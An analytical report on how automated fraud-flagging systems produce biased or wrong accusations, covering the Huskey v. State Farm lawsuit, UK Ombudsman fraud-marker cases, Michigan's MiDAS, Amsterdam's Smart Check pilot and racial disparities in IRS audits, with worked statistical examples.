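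The survey asked customers what happened to them, so it can't show which claims the software flagged. A rough calculation suggests that fraud flags alone are unlikely to explain the gap in requests for extra documents. Suppose every flagged customer has to send extra documents, and staff ask unflagged customers of both races for them equally often. To produce the gap, the share of claims flagged would have to be at least 18 percentage points higher for Black customers, or about nine points higher at the low end of the survey's margin of error. Fremtind considers it realistic to flag only 2–6% of all claims. State Farm may flag far more, and the complaint describes software that picks out complex claims as well as suspicious ones, which could affect many more customers. The handlers, the type of damage or the age of the homes could also explain some of the gap.

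State Farm denies discriminating. In its motion to dismiss, State Farm (2023) called the survey's categories arbitrary and said nothing indicated that the survey controlled for factors other than race. It also argued that the plaintiffs hadn't identified the algorithms, explained how they were biased, or shown that they affected either woman's claim. These objections are reasonable, since most of the complaint's information about the software comes from inference, vendors' marketing and State Farm's own publicity. But the plaintiffs could hardly have been more specific, because State Farm keeps its screening methods confidential to protect its anti-fraud work.

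### What the court has decided

In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall let part of the case against State Farm continue. She did not find that the company's software was biased, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case. Her *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2023) says a disparate-impact claim needs a statistical disparity, a specific policy, and a causal connection between them. She accepted the survey as plausible evidence of a disparity and the use of algorithmic tools as the policy. She inferred the connection from the allegation that anti-fraud algorithms are prone to bias.

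Only one of the plaintiffs' three claims under the Fair Housing Act survived. That claim relies on the act's ban on discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. The judge treated home insurance as such a service because lenders require borrowers to insure their homes, and she held that it remains one after the buyer moves in. She acknowledged that the appeals court for the region had not yet applied this ban to the handling of insurance claims.

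State Farm also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which stops general federal laws from interfering with state insurance regulation. The judge rejected this argument for now because State Farm hadn't shown that Illinois law requires or condones claims handling with racially unequal effects. She dismissed Huskey's request for an order changing State Farm's practices because Huskey was no longer a customer.

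The case has moved slowly since then. In February 2024, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence limited its first phase to tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from straightforward ones. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, he noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and left class-wide claims data for a second phase. He also rejected State Farm's proposal to cover only machine learning and artificial intelligence, so a tool that applied a simple fixed rule could also be included.

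The plaintiffs had subpoenaed seven outside companies, including Salesforce, Duck Creek and Verisk. The court put the subpoenas on hold while it considered State Farm's request for a protective order. In January 2025, it granted the request and denied most of the plaintiffs' motion to compel State Farm to hand over more (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). It granted the protective order "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs can raise the issue again.

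The parties were still exchanging evidence in February 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which last updated the docket in June 2026, lists no relief and no decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court refused to dismiss the case in September 2023, though Bailey, in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*, dates the refusal to March.

The plaintiffs could have difficulty getting a class certified. In an earlier discrimination suit against State Farm, a judge held that an analysis of Illinois claims data wasn't enough on its own to justify a class, according to The New York Times' *Where State Farm Sees ‘a Lot of Fraud,’ Black Customers See Discrimination* (2023). A former employee who had worked at the company for 28 years then alleged that it used fraud as a pretext to deny Black customers' claims. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity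 Commission sided with her, but it deals with how employers treat their staff, so its finding doesn't settle how State Farm treated claimants. Her allegation is also about decisions made by people, which new software wouldn't necessarily change.

The proposed class in *Huskey* includes Black customers in the six states who had to send extra documents, had at least three interactions or waited more than a month. Of the 151 Black customers in the survey, 134 met at least one of these conditions. At least 61% of the white customers did too, because only 39% were paid within a month. Meeting any of these conditions is therefore very weak evidence that software flagged a particular claim.

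If the plaintiffs are right, the failure began with the flag, and employees made it worse by treating flagged customers with more suspicion. The plaintiffs also allege a feedback loop, but the survey contains no evidence on retraining. The clearest lesson so far is that an insurer should be able to list every tool that sorts its claims, including simple rules, and to compare how long flagged and unflagged customers wait. State Farm handles about 24,000 claims a day, according to Huskey and Wynn, so its data could test the allegation far better than a survey of 799 people.

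### Fraud markers before the Ombudsman

Decisions by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service show what evidence an insurer had when it accused a customer. To record someone on the CIFAS database, an insurer needs reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed or attempted fraud. The evidence must be clear and rigorous enough that the insurer could confidently report the matter to the police, but it need not be enough for a conviction.

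In the dispute over a no-claims certificate (DRN 5655707), esure had good evidence that the document was false, but the evidence didn't show who had altered it. Some drivers buy cover through a "ghost broker", a fraudster who poses as an insurance agent and may forge documents without telling the customer. A document check can't show whether that happened.

Admiral's case against the customer with an undisclosed conviction (DRN 5516395) raised a similar difficulty. An insurer can easily prove that a customer had a conviction, but it is harder to prove why the customer left it out. Under the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, an insurer that cancels a policy from the start can generally keep the premium only if the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, and must return it if the customer was careless. A reviewer therefore needs to save the exact question the customer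 answered, the date of the conviction and the customer's explanation, because the words "conviction not disclosed" alone don't show whether the customer lied or forgot.

A customer who disputes a marker normally complains to the insurer first and then to the Ombudsman. If the evidence is insufficient, the Ombudsman can direct the insurer to remove the marker and pay compensation, and the decision binds the insurer once the customer accepts it. But removing the entry from the shared database doesn't correct the insurer's own files. If those files still list the claim or application as confirmed fraud, the next model will be trained on that label even though the insurer has had to withdraw the accusation.

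Both disputes were mainly about whether the insurer, in its review, had been too quick to conclude from a false statement that the customer was dishonest. They can't show how often insurers make that mistake, because many customers never find out about a marker or never complain, and insurers settle some complaints before the Ombudsman decides them.

### MiDAS: a mismatch becomes a fraud finding

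In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for people who had claimed benefits while working. Until August 2015, the system could find someone guilty of fraud without any decision by an employee.

Some false flags came from the way the system compared wages. Employers reported what they had paid each worker in a quarter, while claimants reported their earnings week by week. To compare the two, the system could spread the quarterly wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine. Spread evenly, the wages come to $400 a week, so the person seems to have hidden nine weeks of earnings, even though both the employer and the claimant reported accurately.

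The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account, asking about the discrepancy and whether the person had deliberately given false information. Claimants had ten days to reply. If they didn't, the system issued a finding of fraud. Many had stopped receiving benefits months earlier and had no reason to check the account, and some letters went to old addresses.

A claimant accused of fraud could have to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount. For nine weeks of benefits at $362 a week, the claimant would owe $3,258 in benefits and a $13,032 penalty, a total of $16,290 before interest. The state could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only after it had taken the money.

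### How many findings were wrong

After a federal lawsuit, Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined its fraud findings. It first reported on 22,427 fully automated cases and reversed 93% of them, the figure people usually quote. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018), an IEEE Spectrum article, gives results for a larger set of cases.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Wrong |
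|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these come to about 44,000 wrong findings out of 62,784, or 70%. The percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all honest claimants. A reversed finding means that the agency couldn't support its accusation of fraud. The claimant may still not have been entitled to the money, since people can be overpaid by mistake.

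The error rate was 85% in cases without human involvement and 44% in cases with it. Some or all of the difference may come from the cases themselves, because the agency didn't assign them to people at random. Employees may have received more of the cases in which the claimant replied or an employer supplied details, and those cases could have differed from the start.

The 44% figure could result from very different standards of review. If 56% of the flags that reached employees were for real fraud and the employees agreed with every flag, exactly 44% of their findings would be wrong, and their review would have changed nothing. But if only 15% of the flags were for real fraud, the same share as in the automated cases, and the employees recognised 80% of the frauds and cleared 89% of the honest claimants, their review would protect about 756 honest people in every 1,000 flags. They would uphold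 120 flags correctly and about 94 wrongly, so about 44% of their findings would still be wrong.

To tell these situations apart, the agency would need to know how many flags its employees cleared and whether they were right to do so, but the re-examination covered only the findings of fraud. Better still, the agency could have randomly chosen half of a batch of similar flags for employees to review, and penalized no one until a second group had checked the whole batch.

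Even on the most favourable reading, reviewers left nearly 10,000 wrong fraud findings in place. Some human involvement wasn't enough to make the findings reliable, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to people.

By 2017, Michigan had refunded about $21 million. In July 2022, the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages for violations of their right to due process under the state constitution. That October, Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement with people whose money it had wrongly taken.

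MiDAS's flags were weak evidence of fraud, because a difference between two databases doesn't show which one is wrong, let alone that someone lied. Without human review, those flags then led to penalties. Insurers also compare databases and can make a similar error. For example, a policy can look eight days old because a system reset its start date. Insurers should also be careful about treating silence as suspicious. California's guidance counts a policyholder who stops cooperating as a red flag, which is sensible if an investigator has spoken to that person, but much less sensible if the only contact was a message in an app the customer no longer uses.

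### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications to decide which to investigate. MIT Technology Review investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and describes it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and past applications, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose a type of model whose calculations people could inspect, paid for outside advice and consulted welfare recipients, who opposed the idea.

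The model learned from roughly 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the labels reflected their suspicions as well as applicants' behaviour. When the city tested the first version, it found that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, even though nationality wasn't an input.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count more than others. In a standard version of the method, each case gets the weight

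share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label ÷ share of cases with both

Suppose the data contain 1,000 investigations from each of two groups, and investigators found a problem in 500 cases from group A and 300 from group B. If the problem rate did not depend on the group, there would be 400 in each. Each problem case in A therefore counts as 0.8 of a case, and each one in B as 1.33. Cases without a problem get a weight of 1.2 in A and 0.86 in B. In the weighted data, both groups have a problem rate of 40%.

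Reweighting made the difference between the groups much smaller in tests. However, like other weighting methods, it can't make up for kinds of applicants that nobody investigated. It also assumes that none of the difference between the groups is real, and it equalises only the groups that someone thought to include.

In 2023, the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the training data. The difference could also be due to chance, because a pilot of this size produces few wrong flags. For example, if a model wrongly flagged 45 of 750 honest women and 35 of 750 honest men, the gap could easily be luck. A city can't safely assume that such a gap is luck, but it also shouldn't redesign a model around every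 one.

Smart Check also had to be better than the existing process, in which caseworkers decided which applications to pass to investigators. The pilot didn't show a clear advantage over the caseworkers. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on it.

The failure came from the training data and then from the correction, which worked in tests but not on new applicants. The city reviewed the project well. It measured how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group, compared the model with its own staff, and stopped before the model became part of normal work. Insurers could run the same kind of pilot, in which a retrained model scores live claims for a few months but no one acts on the scores. They would compare the model's flags with those of the handlers and investigate a sample of the claims that neither flagged.

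### Racial disparities in American tax audits

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated that it nevertheless audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They used IRS data and estimated race from names and addresses. The range is wide because race had to be estimated. One method counts each person as partly Black according to the estimated probability, and tends to understate the disparity. The other uses a regression on the same probabilities and tends to overstate it, so the true figure probably lies between them.

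Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. The IRS audited these people more often, and a larger share of them were Black, but it also audited Black claimants much more often than other claimants.

Differences in how much the groups underpaid did not explain the higher audit rate for Black taxpayers. The researchers tested this with the IRS's random audits, because the agency had chosen its ordinary audits with the methods under suspicion. They used the random results to simulate different ways of choosing audits and check which taxpayers each one selected. Choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax would not have led to a higher audit rate for Black taxpayers.

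The disparity depended heavily on what the IRS tried to predict. Three choices tended to increase the audit rate of Black taxpayers:

- keeping the share of audits that find nothing as low as possible, which favours returns with a likely error over returns with a large one;
- looking for wrongly claimed credits and not for all unpaid tax;
- limiting how many of the more complex returns with the credit, such as those with business income, could be selected.

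Each choice has a plausible reason. An audit that finds nothing burdens an honest person, the government pays out refundable credits in cash, and auditors can check a simple return by mail. But together the choices direct audits toward small, common errors by people with little money. In May 2023, the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's initial work supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates.

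The flagging failed because of the choice of what the model should predict. Better auditors wouldn't have fixed this, because even auditors who judged every return correctly could have received too many from one group. More accurate predictions wouldn't necessarily have fixed it either, if the model was predicting the wrong thing.

A manager who judges a special investigation unit by the share of its investigations that find fraud encourages it to pick small, easily proved cases over large claims that are worth more to investigate. If customers in poorer areas more often lack receipts for small items, the unit will also investigate them more often. Before training a model, an insurer with some randomly audited claims can use them to test two ways of selecting cases, by the likelihood of finding fraud and by the value of investigating the claim. It can then see how many honest customers in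 each area would be investigated under each method.
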